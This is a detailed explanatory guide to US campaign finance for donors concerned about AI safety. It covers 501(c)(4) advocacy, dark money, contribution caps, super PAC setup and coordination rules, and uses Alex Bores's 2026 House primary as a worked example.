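In 2026 Public First Action ran advertisements saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and telling viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* uses the ads to show how little separates educating the public from influencing an election. Which of the two the ads count as matters a good deal to the group, partly because Anthropic barred the use of its $20 million gift in federal elections.

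Tax law can treat an advertisement as political activity even if it doesn't tell viewers how to vote. Transformer suggests that such an advertisement may escape the IRS's definition because it lacks that instruction, but that reason isn't enough. This one named a politician seeking re-election, praised him and linked him to a position on AI, and the words that Transformer quotes don't mention a bill or an approaching vote. But they do ask viewers to contact an official about policy, and the group campaigns on that policy all the time. An IRS examiner could reasonably decide either way, and would be more likely to call it election work if it ran shortly before the politician's primary.

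The group's position would have been much safer if the advertisement had named a bill, run in the week before a vote on it and asked Gottheimer to vote yes, because most of the factors would then have favoured the group. But that advertisement would have done less to make Gottheimer look good to New Jersey voters, which a group may care about more than it can admit.

Election law applies narrower tests than tax law, so the two often classify the same advertisement differently. The examples below use a fictional member of Congress named Smith.

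| Advertisement | Tax law | Election law |
|---|---|---|
| "Vote for Smith" | Election work | Express advocacy |
| A television spot that praises Smith on AI three weeks before her primary and mentions no bill | Probably election work | An electioneering communication |
| A television spot that asks Smith to oppose a bill due for a vote next week, three weeks before her primary | Probably issue advocacy | An electioneering communication |
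| One of a long series of spots praising several members on AI, a year before any election | Probably issue advocacy | Neither |

The third row shows that a group may have to report an advertisement to the FEC even though the ad doesn't count toward the group's limit on election work. A mailer that praised Smith three weeks before her primary would probably count as election work for tax purposes, but election law might not require the group to report it, because mail can't be an electioneering communication.

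Election law separately requires an organisation whose major purpose is to elect or defeat federal candidates to register as a political committee and disclose its donors. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that critics have sometimes argued that 501(c)(4) groups should have to register too. A group that keeps election work well below half therefore protects itself under both tax and election law.

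### Who learns the donors' names

People who give to a 501(c)(4) group for its general work can usually stay anonymous. The group tells the IRS about its large donors, but the public doesn't see who they are. The group must publish how much it spent on campaigns and which political organisations it paid, but it does so in an annual return that normally appears after the election.

A donor loses this protection by giving money for election advertisements. A group that spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures must name anyone who gave it more than $200 for that purpose. Since a court ruling in 2018, this has included people who gave to influence federal elections without choosing a particular advertisement. For electioneering communications, the group must name people who gave $1,000 or more to pay for them. The group would therefore have to name the donor who gave $40 million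 for the Senate primary if it spent the money on advertisements. If she had given the money without specifying a purpose and the group had later chosen the primary itself, her name could have stayed private.

The group can also give money to a super PAC, which then lists the group as its donor, so voters can't see who supplied the money. Critics call this "dark money". Campaign Legal Center and CREW cite an estimate that nearly $2 billion of it went into the 2024 federal elections, including more than $304 million from a single group that supported Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, so the donation was public under his name (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

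Public First Action has used the anonymous route, passing at least $5.5 million to its three allied super PACs by the spring of 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. None of that could have come from Anthropic, the group's only publicly known donor, because of the restriction on its gift, so it must have come from people whose names voters don't know. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its policy issues and wants AI companies to be more open. It also noted that Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the industry's side, names all its donors, although it funds a 501(c)(4) group that doesn't.

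Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the allied super PACs, more than any other named individual donor. He told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He gave openly himself because he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

Cohen is right that the practice is standard, and $5.5 million is far less than either party's supporters moved this way in 2024. But a standard practice can still be bad, so his reply doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency. A stronger defence might be that people in the AI industry could damage their careers by opposing it in public. Public First Action didn't make that argument because it declined to discuss its donors. Two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, did give to the super PACs under their own names, but their employer also supports AI regulation,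 so someone at a rival company might risk more by doing the same.

Transformer itself acknowledges that the comparison with AI companies is imperfect, because openness about AI models helps outsiders find dangerous flaws, while openness about donations helps prevent corruption. But Public First Action is asking voters and politicians to trust it over a richer opponent, and anonymous money makes that trust harder to earn.

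### The case for moving money out of charities

Some safety donors argue that people who now give to research charities should give to 501(c)(4) groups instead, mainly because research already has plenty of money and political advocacy has very little. In 2025, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised more than $30 million, and MATS, which trains new safety researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the main 501(c)(4) groups in the field, spent $310,000 on lobbying that year. Eight large technology companies together spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session.

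They add that safety research may achieve little unless the law makes companies use it. Individual donors matter more here than in research, because a person with cash can pay for a 501(c)(4) group's lobbying, which foundations and DAFs can't easily do.

The lost tax deduction is a real cost, but a limited one. Take a donor who earns $5 million a year and gives $1 million to a charity. Under the rules that began in 2026, she can't deduct the first 0.5% of her income that she gives, which is $25,000. The other $975,000 saves her 35%, or $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift really costs her $658,750. If she gives that amount to a 501(c)(4) group instead, she is no worse off. The group has to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to make the switch worthwhile. For someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000, the deduction is worth nothing, so the two gifts cost the same. (The sums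 change if she gives shares.)

The comparison of lobbying budgets is weaker than it looks because it sets a single safety group against eight of the world's largest companies, which also lobby about taxes, competition and many other issues. Legal limits also don't explain why the safety group spent so little. A charity with a budget of $3.2 million that had made the 501(h) election could have spent the same $310,000 on lobbying, using tax-deductible donations. At that scale, a shortage of lobbying suggests that charities haven't lobbied as much as the law allows.

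Other safety donors object that the important choice is between research and advocacy, whatever the organisation's tax status. Several charities that do advocacy, including PauseAI US and Palisade, are also short of money, perhaps because the big funders dislike that kind of work. Supporters of the switch reply that such charities can at least apply to foundations and DAFs. The original count of Coefficient Giving's 2025 policy grants also missed several large ones, so the imbalance is probably smaller than it first appeared.

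Lobbying is hard to judge from outside, and this objection should worry a donor most. A research institute publishes papers that other experts can assess, but a lobbyist's best work may be a private conversation that kept a bad clause out of a bill. A donor who can't tell good lobbyists from bad ones may waste her money even if the field as a whole needs more funding.

Some advisers would go further and put the money directly into elections. One has estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Others haven't checked this personal estimate, and it depends heavily on finding the right race at the right time. The donor would also have to give publicly and could give a candidate only small amounts.

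## Capped contributions to candidates, parties and PACs

The $3,500 cap on gifts to a candidate in each election applies to every donor, however wealthy. The cap was $3,300 in the previous cycle, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Campaign professionals call money given under caps like this "hard money". Spouses have separate limits even if only one has an income, as the FEC's *Contribution limits for party committees* explains, so a billionaire and her husband could together give a candidate $14,000 over a primary and a general election.

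| Recipient | Cap on one person's gifts | Most she could give in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate | $3,500 per election | $7,000 |
| A traditional PAC | $5,000 a year | $10,000 |
| A party's state and local committees in one state | $10,000 a year combined | $20,000 |
| A national party committee's general account | $44,300 a year | $88,600 |
| Each of that committee's special accounts | $132,900 a year | $265,800 |

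Most of the amount a donor can give a party is reserved for special accounts, which pay only for presidential conventions, recounts and lawsuits, and headquarters buildings. Each party has three national committees, one for the party as a whole and one each for its Senate and House campaigns. A donor who gave the maximum to every account at all three would contribute $1,063,200 a year, of which only $132,900 could help pay for campaigns.

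### Many donors and one billionaire

A billionaire such as Dustin Moskovitz can personally give a candidate only $7,000, so the total a candidate receives depends on how many people give. Five hundred well-paid engineers who each give that amount can supply $3.5 million.

The campaign can spend only half of that $3.5 million on the primary. It may collect general-election money early, but it has to hold that money until the general election and normally has to refund it if the candidate loses the primary. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who goes to Congress, so the five hundred donors would effectively be providing $1.75 million.

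Five hundred donors giving the full $7,000 would be extraordinary. Tom Smith, who volunteered in a New York congressional primary in 2026, calculated that the median candidate for an open House seat who raises substantial money has just 28 such donors. A hundred of them on a campaign's first day would come close to the record for first-day fundraising.

Anthropic's staff have come closer to this than most groups. By the end of March 2026 they had made 302 campaign contributions worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about seventy donors. The median donor gave $6,500, but the three largest donors gave about $285,000, nearly a third of the total. OpenAI's staff had made 162 contributions worth just over $300,000, and many of the largest donors there seemed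 to work on safety.

The top two recipients of the Anthropic money in Transformer's analysis were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, state legislators running for Congress, who together received about a third of it. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and Wiener wrote California's SB 53, which both regulate developers of the most advanced AI models. A later count in Transformer's *Anthropic* put staff gifts at $263,000 for Bores, $202,199 for Wiener and $191,863 for Manny Rutinel, another House candidate. Dozens of the donors had given exactly $7,000 to one of these candidates.

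A rich donor can still help a campaign by persuading other people to give. Research by the economist Marco Battaglini measured top donors' influence by studying what happened after they died, since their deaths were unrelated to the campaigns. Candidates who lost a top donor became less likely to win later elections. The size of the donor's own gifts didn't explain the effect, which seemed to come from the donor's fundraising and social networks. A billionaire who brings a hundred friends to a fundraiser may therefore raise $700,000 for a candidate if each friend gives $7,000, though reimbursing them would be a crime.

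### Traditional PACs and AnthroPAC

A new traditional PAC may give a candidate only $3,500 per election, the same as an individual. The limit rises to $5,000 once the PAC has been registered for six months, has received contributions from more than 50 people and has given to at least five federal candidates. Safety donors who form a PAC in April for a June primary will therefore not get the higher limit in time. A donor who has already given a candidate the maximum also cannot give more through a PAC that she knows will pass the money to that candidate.

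Companies may not give to federal candidates, but they may set up a PAC, pay its running costs and invite shareholders and senior or professional staff to contribute. Anthropic announced one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. It had raised $119,019 by late May, when Transformer reported that the PAC had not yet chosen any candidates and would probably support both parties. Transformer later put the total at $360,074, enough to give $10,000 each to 36 candidates once AnthroPAC qualified for that higher limit.

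Sums of that size rarely decide an election. A company PAC is probably more useful for staying on good terms with many members of Congress, and the company's interests will not always match those of a donor who cares only about safety. An Anthropic employee who wants a particular candidate to win does better to give directly to that candidate first. She can then also give to AnthroPAC, because the two caps are separate.

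### Giving to many candidates at once

Until 2014, Congress also limited how much a person could give to all federal candidates, parties and PACs combined. For the 2014 elections the limit was $123,200, of which no more than $48,600 could go to candidates. In *McCutcheon v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down these overall limits but kept the limits on donations to each recipient. A donor may now give $7,000 to one candidate in every House and Senate race, for a total of $3.29 million in 2026.

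The ruling has helped some safety donors. The Anthropic employee who has donated most had given more than $146,000 to campaigns by March 2026, about three times what the old limit allowed a donor to give candidates in 2014. But few candidates have made AI safety a priority. A donor who trusts ten of them can give them $70,000 in total, and after that she has to support candidates she likes less or use her money elsewhere.

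Donors can spread a large sum among several candidates and party committees by making one payment to a joint fundraising committee, which those recipients set up together. The committee divides the money so that no recipient gets more than the law allows. This saves time but doesn't raise any of the caps.

### What parties may now spend with their candidates

Before June 2026, a national party could spend only $65,300 per candidate on advertising and other help that it planned with most of its House candidates, according to Hong and colleagues. The limits for Senate candidates depended on the state's size. The Supreme Court had upheld such limits in 2001, partly because a donor might otherwise give a large sum to the party and have it spend the money as the candidate wished.

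The Court overruled that decision in *NRSC v. FEC* on June 30. It now accepts only one reason for limiting campaign money, which is to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court pointed to two rules, besides the contribution caps, that keep donors from using a party to give a candidate extra money. Parties and candidates have to disclose their donors, and any money a donor directs to a candidate through a party counts as her own gift to that candidate.

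Those rules remain, and so does the ban on company gifts to national parties. A donor may now give $51,300 to a joint fundraising committee, which passes $7,000 to a candidate and $44,300 to the candidate's party. The party may spend all of its share on advertisements it designs with the candidate. The donor is not allowed to tell the party to do this, and shouldn't give on the understanding that it will. Hong and colleagues expect joint fundraising to grow and warn that donors may face closer scrutiny if a party gift seems meant for one candidate.

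Safety donors probably gain less from this ruling than loyal party donors do. The limits the Court struck down applied to special party spending in general elections, and parties put most of their money into close races, whereas Bores and Wiener both ran in heavily Democratic districts. A party committee also has no particular reason to favour a candidate for worrying about AI, so a donor who gives it $44,300 is mostly funding its ordinary priorities.

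### State limits in California and New York

State law sets the caps for state offices, which matter to safety donors because state legislators have written the main AI safety laws. In 2025–2026, a donor could give $5,900 per election to a candidate for California's legislature and $39,200 to a candidate for governor. A donor could therefore give a candidate for governor $78,400 across a primary and a general election, eleven times the limit for a US Senate candidate in the same state.

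Since late 2022, New York has let a donor give up to $6,000 to a candidate for the state Assembly, $10,000 for the state Senate and $18,000 for statewide office, with half for the primary and half for the general election. Both states let companies give to state candidates, but New York limits a company to $5,000 a year in total. An AI company can therefore give directly to the governor who will sign or veto its state's AI bill, although it can't give to members of Congress.

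### Why campaigns prefer hard money

A campaign can spend hard money on whatever it needs, without an outside group having to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before they consider help from super PACs. Campaign money lets candidates pay staff and control the message, whereas an outside group may run a foolish advertisement that voters blame on the candidate.

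Some of these needs are very ordinary. Smith describes the Bores campaign's best volunteer spending an hour and a half each day fetching and returning the candidate's car, because the campaign wouldn't pay for a nearby parking space. It also lacked a good graphic designer. A super PAC with millions of dollars couldn't have paid for either, since that would have been a contribution to the campaign. (The campaign did eventually solve the parking problem.)

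Hard money given to a candidate also buys more television advertising than the same amount given to a super PAC. During the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, federal law requires broadcasters to charge candidates no more than their most favoured commercial customers pay for the same kind of slot. Super PACs have no such right, and they often pay far more in those weeks because many advertisers want the same slots.

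The last advantage comes from giving early. Campaigns announce how much they raised on their first day and report their fundraising every quarter, and unions and politicians use those figures to judge who can win. A large early total attracts endorsements and may discourage rivals from running. For reasons like these, some safety donors say that a dollar of hard money helps a candidate more than five times as much as a dollar spent by an outside group. The Bores campaign produced unusually detailed estimates that can be used to test this claim.

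### What a gift to Alex Bores was worth

Bores entered the race for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, on October 20, 2025. The same day Eric Neyman, who was organising a group to rank political donations for people worried about AI, published an estimate that Bores had a 20% chance of winning. He estimated that every extra $85,000 given that day would raise that chance by one percentage point.

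Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes in the district's Democratic primary, where about 90,000 people usually vote. He assumed that the campaign would have to spend $300 to gain each vote, three times his figure for an ordinary primary, because advertising in New York is expensive. On those assumptions, spending $300,000 would gain 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at a cost of about $190,000 per point.

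He then divided by 2.5, because money given on the first day would help Bores win endorsements as well as buy advertising, and got about $75,000. He added roughly a tenth because a richer campaign might provoke the AI industry's super PAC to spend more against it. For gifts made later in 2025 he divided by 2, which gave a final figure of $105,000 per point. A donor who missed the first day would therefore lose about 20% of the effect. In December Neyman warned that gifts made after the new year would be worth little more than half as much as gifts made that month, because the public wouldn't see them until April.

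Neyman admitted that he had no good source for the cost of a vote, which he based partly on figures that experts mention in passing. Another donor later rebuilt his model and found its structure reasonable, but replaced its single values with ranges. In the new version, the cost of a percentage point had a 50% chance of being between $36,000 and $380,000, compared with Neyman's range of $40,000 to $170,000 for gifts on the first day. Nearly all the added uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. The donor also suspected that Neyman had underestimated how much opposition the gifts would provoke.

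By April 2026, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* gave Bores a 30% chance of winning and estimated that a donation had lost about three-quarters of its value. Another $3,500 would bring in about five votes and raise his chance by little more than 0.01 percentage points, or very roughly $350,000 per point. Each vote was about 1.5 times as valuable because the race looked closer than Neyman had expected, but so much money had entered the race that each dollar bought only 40% as many votes. New donations also no longer did much to impress endorsers, because the last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary had passed.

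That deadline also changed his advice on the second $3,500, which Bores couldn't spend before the general election. In October, Neyman had thought this half of the gift an excellent bargain. It would make the campaign look strong, and if Bores lost the primary, as was 80% likely, the donor would get it back. Once it no longer impressed anyone, he told donors to give only the first half. (He still recommended the full $7,000 for Wiener, because California sends the top two candidates in a primary to the general election whatever their party, so Wiener could face a real contest in November.)

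Bores lost on June 23 with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%, with nearly all the votes counted, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). By then super PACs had spent about $18 million for him and $8 million against him, sums that contributions from safety donors could hardly match. Bores began the year with $2 million in his campaign account and Lasher with $1.2 million, according to Len's Political Notes' *Alex Bores New York 12* (2026), so money wasn't Bores's main difficulty, at least at first. But Lasher had the support of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, the seat's retiring congressman.

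The result can't show whether Neyman's estimate was right, since he expected Bores to lose, but it gives some idea of what winning would have taken. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic of the industry's super PAC who put Bores within a few thousand votes of the seat. Smith thought that a $3,500 gift had been worth about 25 votes on the first day and about four in June. If the gap was 3,000 votes, those figures imply that closing it would have taken another 120 donors in October or 750 in June. Smith was an enthusiastic volunteer and his numbers may well be too high, but he and Neyman agree that early gifts were several times as effective as late ones.

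### Is hard money worth five times as much?

Smith's example of outside spending is Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary. Zach Wahls led the polls by about 15 points until a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting his opponent, Josh Turek, who won by about 25 points. Smith estimates that the advertising shifted the margin by 75,000 votes, at about $130 per vote, or perhaps $200 if other events also helped Turek.

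| Spending | Rough cost of an extra vote |
|---|---|
| A campaign's own money in an ordinary primary (Neyman) | $100 |
| Super PAC advertising in the Iowa primary (Smith) | $130 to $200 |
| A gift to Bores on his first day (Smith) | $140 |
| A gift to Bores in April 2026 (Neyman's update) | $700 |
| A gift to Bores in June 2026 (Smith) | $875 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because Manhattan is much more expensive than Iowa. In those rows, hard money is 1.3 to 2 times as effective as outside spending. If an early gift is worth 2.5 times as much as a late one, early hard money's advantage grows to 3.3 to 5 times. The claim of "over five times" is therefore at the edge of that range for money given on a campaign's first day, but looks too high for money given in the last weeks.

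However, Smith chose Iowa because of its dramatic swing, and outside groups usually achieve less. If a typical super PAC has to spend $500 to win a vote, hard money could be worth five times as much as super PAC money, even late in the race. Nobody has measured both kinds of spending in the same primary.

The exact ratio hardly matters for a very rich donor. Even if a dollar given to a candidate does as much as five dollars of outside spending, a full gift of $7,000 does only as much as $35,000 of outside spending. For someone prepared to spend $10 million on a race, the capped gift is the best use of the first $7,000, but nearly all her influence will come from the rest of the money.

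### The small donor's advantage

Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing donor in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of giving that do the most good, has concluded that people like him should put politics first. In *Coming around to political donations*, he argues that most charitable money can never go to a candidate because it belongs to foundations or sits in donor-advised funds, and he expects the same of much of the money that Anthropic's employees will give away. The richest donors face the same caps as he does. His own money is therefore unusually well suited to supporting candidates, which large funders can't do in his place, whereas a research charity that loses his $7,000 can ask a foundation to replace it.

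Most small donors lack the resources to investigate candidates. Kaufman normally solves this by giving to a fund with expert staff, but campaign finance rules bar a fund from pooling donors' money and contributing it to candidates. Donors can follow recommendations, such as those of Neyman's group, but have to send the money themselves. A card payment through ActBlue, the platform that handles most online gifts to Democrats, reaches a campaign immediately, for a fee of about 4%. A cheque or bank transfer avoids the fee but may take more than a day.

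Kaufman's argument shows that small donors have an advantage in supporting candidates, but not that supporting candidates does much good. In 2022 he gave to Carrick Flynn, who lost, and he doesn't attribute the defeat to a lack of money. He now looks for candidates whom local voters have already elected to office, as they had Bores. Neyman goes much further and thinks a gift to Bores in December 2025 was about 25 times as good as one to a typical AI safety charity, or 10 times as good for a donor who cares only about preventing AI from taking over.

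Those multiples depend far more on what Bores would have done in Congress than on the cost of votes. Neyman guessed that electing him would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. If one new House member could achieve only a tenth of that, the gift would be only 2.5 times as good as one to the charity, and nobody can yet say with much confidence which estimate is right.

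### The cost of a public record

Anyone can look up who gave to a federal candidate. Campaigns must name people who give more than $200 in total, but ActBlue reports every gift it passes on, so even a $3 donation can appear under the donor's name. A future employer in government may find it.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, published in October 2025, tries to estimate the damage, drawing on conversations with experts and people with direct experience. About 4,000 federal jobs are political appointments, for which an administration openly looks for loyalty. One person reportedly lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years before. The roughly 2.4 million civil servants are supposed to be hired without regard to politics, and checking their donations is illegal. But the author suspects that the Trump administration sometimes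 checks anyway, and guesses that having given Democrats more than $10,000 makes a civil service job about 20% harder to get.

The 20% figure is one person's impression, and the story about the $25 gift is second-hand. The author has heard no similar story about a civil service job, and a government contact thought donations mattered little for technical posts below leadership level. For someone who doesn't want to work in government, the downside is probably close to zero.

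Small gifts do the least for a candidate relative to the harm they can do to the donor's career. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* warns that people have ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs by giving less than $10. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared the essay, suggests that people who haven't given to Democrats before should give either nothing or more than $1,000. Giving to both parties doesn't solve the problem. The essay estimates that a donor who wants to change sides would need a convincing story and would have to give the new party about five times as much as they gave the old one.

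According to the essay, people who are seriously considering a policy career and would work for a Republican administration should mostly not give at all, while most technical researchers should feel free to give. Neyman similarly found the gift to Bores clearly worthwhile for most technical researchers and a close call for those who study how to govern AI. So the people who know the most about a candidate's AI policies often have the best reason not to support him publicly. They can still give privately to a 501(c)(4) group, but that money can't go to his campaign.

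Donors also need time to think through the career question, which conflicts with the value of giving early. Neyman published his article on the day Bores announced, and asked people who had perhaps never heard of Bores to give $7,000 before midnight, with their names on the public record. Neyman apologised for the rush and told anyone who felt unsure to wait, even though he thought waiting would make the gift a fifth less valuable.

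## Unlimited but independent spending by super PACs

A donor who wants to spend $10 million supporting one House candidate can give the campaign only $7,000. Since the *SpeechNow* ruling, a super PAC can accept the rest in a single payment. The super PAC must plan its advertisements without the campaign, pay more for airtime than the campaign does, and disclose the donor's name, though sometimes only after the election.

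### From a decision to an advertisement

A super PAC needs no approval before it starts work. Its founders must appoint a treasurer, because a committee without one may not receive or spend money. They must register within 10 days after the committee has raised or spent more than $1,000 in a calendar year. The FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* notes that they can register earlier, using a short online form.

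The form has to name the committee's bank, but most banks want to see the form before they open an account, so the founders should choose a bank first. The bank also needs the committee's tax number, which the IRS issues online. Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), by the law firm Venable, recommends incorporating the committee to protect its founders from liability. It adds that donors often prefer to have the money controlled by a board of directors rather than a hired consultant, who may profit from spending it in a particular way.

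The last column below gives rough estimates for a donor who has cash and a good lawyer.

| Step | Legal deadline | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a treasurer | Before any money comes in or goes out | A day |
| Register with the FEC | Within 10 days of passing $1,000 | A day |
| Get a tax number | None, but the bank needs it | Less than an hour |
| Open a bank account | None, but all money must pass through it | A few days |
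| Receive a wire | None | A day |
| Hire consultants and make an advertisement | None | One to two weeks |
| Buy airtime | None | A few days |
| Report the spending | 24 or 48 hours after the advertisement appears | A day |

Some of these steps can overlap, so a new super PAC could be on air in two or three weeks. In the spring of 2026, Lead Left PAC reported spending more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas within three weeks of its formation, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026). It had ties to experienced Republican operatives, so newcomers would probably take longer. A donor in a hurry can skip the first four steps by giving to an existing super PAC.

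The deadline for reporting an advertisement depends on how close the election is. Up to the 20th day before it, a super PAC has 48 hours to report once its spending on the race reaches $10,000. After that it has 24 hours, and the threshold falls to $1,000. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* explains that the clock starts when the advertisement reaches the public, so a super PAC can book a month of airtime before it has to report any of it. (Television stations keep public files of political orders, which may alert the other side sooner.)

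Many states let a federal super PAC spend on state elections, but some require a separate committee. A donor hoping to defend a legislator who wrote a state AI law should check that state's rules before the race begins.

### What makes an advertisement coordinated

If a super PAC coordinates an advertisement with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate. Super PACs may not contribute to candidates, so all of the spending is illegal, not just the part above $3,500. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, an advertisement is coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test covering who paid for it, what it contains and what contact took place.

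A super PAC's advertisement always meets the payment part, because someone other than the campaign paid for it. It meets the content part at any time of year if it calls for a vote for or against a candidate or reuses the campaign's own material. In the 90 days before a House or Senate candidate's primary or general election, an advertisement also meets the content part if it names the candidate and runs in her district or state. For presidential candidates, this period starts 120 days before a state's primary and lasts until the general election. Almost any advertisement that could help a candidate in the last weeks of a primary therefore meets the content part, so whether it counts as coordinated depends on contact between the super PAC and the campaign.

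Any one of these is enough:

- The campaign asks for the advertisement, or agrees when the people paying for it suggest it.
- The campaign takes a material part in decisions about its content, audience, timing or placement.
- The campaign tells the people paying for it about its plans or needs, and they use what they learned.
- A consultant who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days uses or passes on its private information.
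- A former employee or contractor of the campaign does the same within 120 days of leaving.

Nobody has to make a formal agreement. Contact with the candidate's opponent or with a party committee can count as well.

The rule on consultants is awkward for donors who want to act quickly, because the people who know a district best have often just worked for one of its candidates. A super PAC may still hire them, and their consulting firm can protect itself with a "firewall", a written policy that prohibits staff who serve the campaign from sharing information with staff who serve the super PAC. The firewall doesn't protect the firm if evidence shows that private information was shared anyway. In that case, the super PAC has made an illegal contribution, but the candidate hasn't accepted one unless the campaign was involved in some other way.

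Public information is mostly exempt from the coordination rules. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry 2026), published by the Brennan Center, which favours stricter rules, reports that James Talarico and Jasmine Crockett, Democratic candidates in the 2026 Texas Senate race, posted strategies on their websites that could guide friendly super PACs. The exemption doesn't cover requests, so a careful campaign would publish such material without asking anyone for advertisements. Candidates may also raise money jointly with a super PAC, which the FEC allowed in 2024. A joint committee set up by Senator John Cornyn raised more than $261,000 for the super PAC that supported him.

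These exceptions weaken the courts' reason for allowing unlimited gifts, because a candidate who can publish instructions and help raise the money has a good deal of control over supposedly independent spending.

### A donor who advises the candidate

Suppose a donor works unpaid through January and February, helping a House candidate named Lee write her AI platform. Lee's primary is on June 23. In April the donor decides to give $5 million to a super PAC that will advertise for Lee.

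If the donor and Lee have discussed only policy, the gift is probably legal. The regulation protects a candidate's answers to questions about her positions, so the donor may ask whether Lee would vote to override state AI laws. It doesn't clearly protect advice that a donor volunteers. But a discussion counts as coordination only if the campaign reveals something about its plans or needs, and policy advice passes from the donor to the campaign.

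Conversations about policy easily turn to campaigning. Lee might mention a private poll in which older voters worried about chatbots that imitate their grandchildren, and add that she will run television advertisements about this worry in May. If the donor tells the super PAC what she said and it then makes an advertisement for older voters, the advertisement is coordinated.

The outcome is less certain if the donor knows about the poll, sends the money and tells the super PAC nothing. She would have a good defence, because the super PAC pays for the advertisement and a donor isn't automatically its agent. That defence would be weaker if she had founded the super PAC, supplied nearly all its money or approved its scripts.

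A short exchange could also make her advertisements count as coordinated, even if she and Lee never discussed them again. If she tells Lee that she may pay for advertisements about Lee's AI record, and Lee replies that this would be wonderful, Lee may have agreed to a suggestion from the person paying.

If Lee's campaign had paid the donor as a consultant until February 28, the 120-day period would last until June 28, five days after the primary. The donor could still pay for advertisements herself or work for the super PAC during that time, but nobody could use what she had learned inside the campaign.

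The safest course is for her to stop discussing the campaign with Lee before she considers the gift, and to keep a record of what they did discuss. She should then choose a super PAC whose staff have had no contact with Lee and let the staff make the decisions, although this wastes some of her knowledge. She may point them to Lee's published platform, but they may quote only briefly from it, because republishing campaign material can itself lead to an illegal contribution.

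If Lee already sits in Congress, offering her the $5 million in return for a vote would still be a crime, even if the advertisements were independent.

### The exception for canvassing

Door-to-door canvassing is the main activity that a super PAC can plan with a campaign. In January 2024 Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group that works on state and local races, asked the FEC whether it could consult federal candidates about a paid canvassing programme. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024) allowed the consultation.

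The opinion relies on a gap between two rules. The test for coordinated advertisements covers "public communications", such as broadcasts, newspaper advertisements, mass mailings and telephone banks. The FEC decided that canvassing is not one of these, because the group would choose the homes itself instead of paying for access to someone else's audience, and because canvassers talk to voters face to face. A separate rule covers coordinated spending on anything other than communications. The FEC decided that scripts and leaflets are communications, so that rule doesn't cover the cost of producing and delivering them either.

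A super PAC makes an illegal contribution if it charges a campaign less than the market price for the voters' answers that its canvassers collect.

Anyone may rely on the opinion if their plans match the Texas group's in every important respect. The group did not plan to drive voters to the polls or hand out the candidates' own leaflets, so a super PAC that did either would be taking a risk. Campaign Legal Center's *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing* reports that Elon Musk's America PAC spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Donald Trump in 2024, much of it on coordinated canvassing. Turning Point Action, a 501(c)(4) group, ran a door-knocking operation costing more than $100 million and reported none of it to the FEC.

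For the donor who has talked too freely with Lee, canvassing may be the best remaining option. She could pay people to knock on doors, and she could discuss with the campaign which neighbourhoods they should visit. But this may not still be legal in 2028. Campaign Legal Center and CREW sued over the FEC opinion that allows it on May 6, 2026, and argue that Congress told the FEC to treat all spending coordinated with a candidate as a contribution. Their reading fits the statute better than the FEC's, because the gap the opinion relies on comes from the FEC's own regulations.

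### What independence costs

Super PACs are at their greatest disadvantage when buying television ads. Stations have to give candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, and outside groups pay "multiple times" as much, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An analyst told Fortune (2015) that super PACs might pay three times the candidates' price, and perhaps ten times the standard rate as an election heated up. A super PAC's $9 million buys airtime that a campaign could get for $3 million if the super PAC pays three times the candidates' price, or for $900,000 if it pays ten times.

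In 2026, staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, issued guidance extending the candidates' discounted rate to advertisements that parties plan with candidates and to advertisements by joint fundraising committees that include a candidate. A federal appeals court set the guidance aside on August 25, according to Inside Global Tech's *Fourth Circuit Sets Aside FCC Media Bureau Guidance on Lowest Unit Charge* (2026). The Supreme Court let the new rates take effect in September and put the appeals court's ruling on hold on October 8, according to Law360's *High Court Puts 4th Circ. Political Ad Rate Ruling On Ice*.

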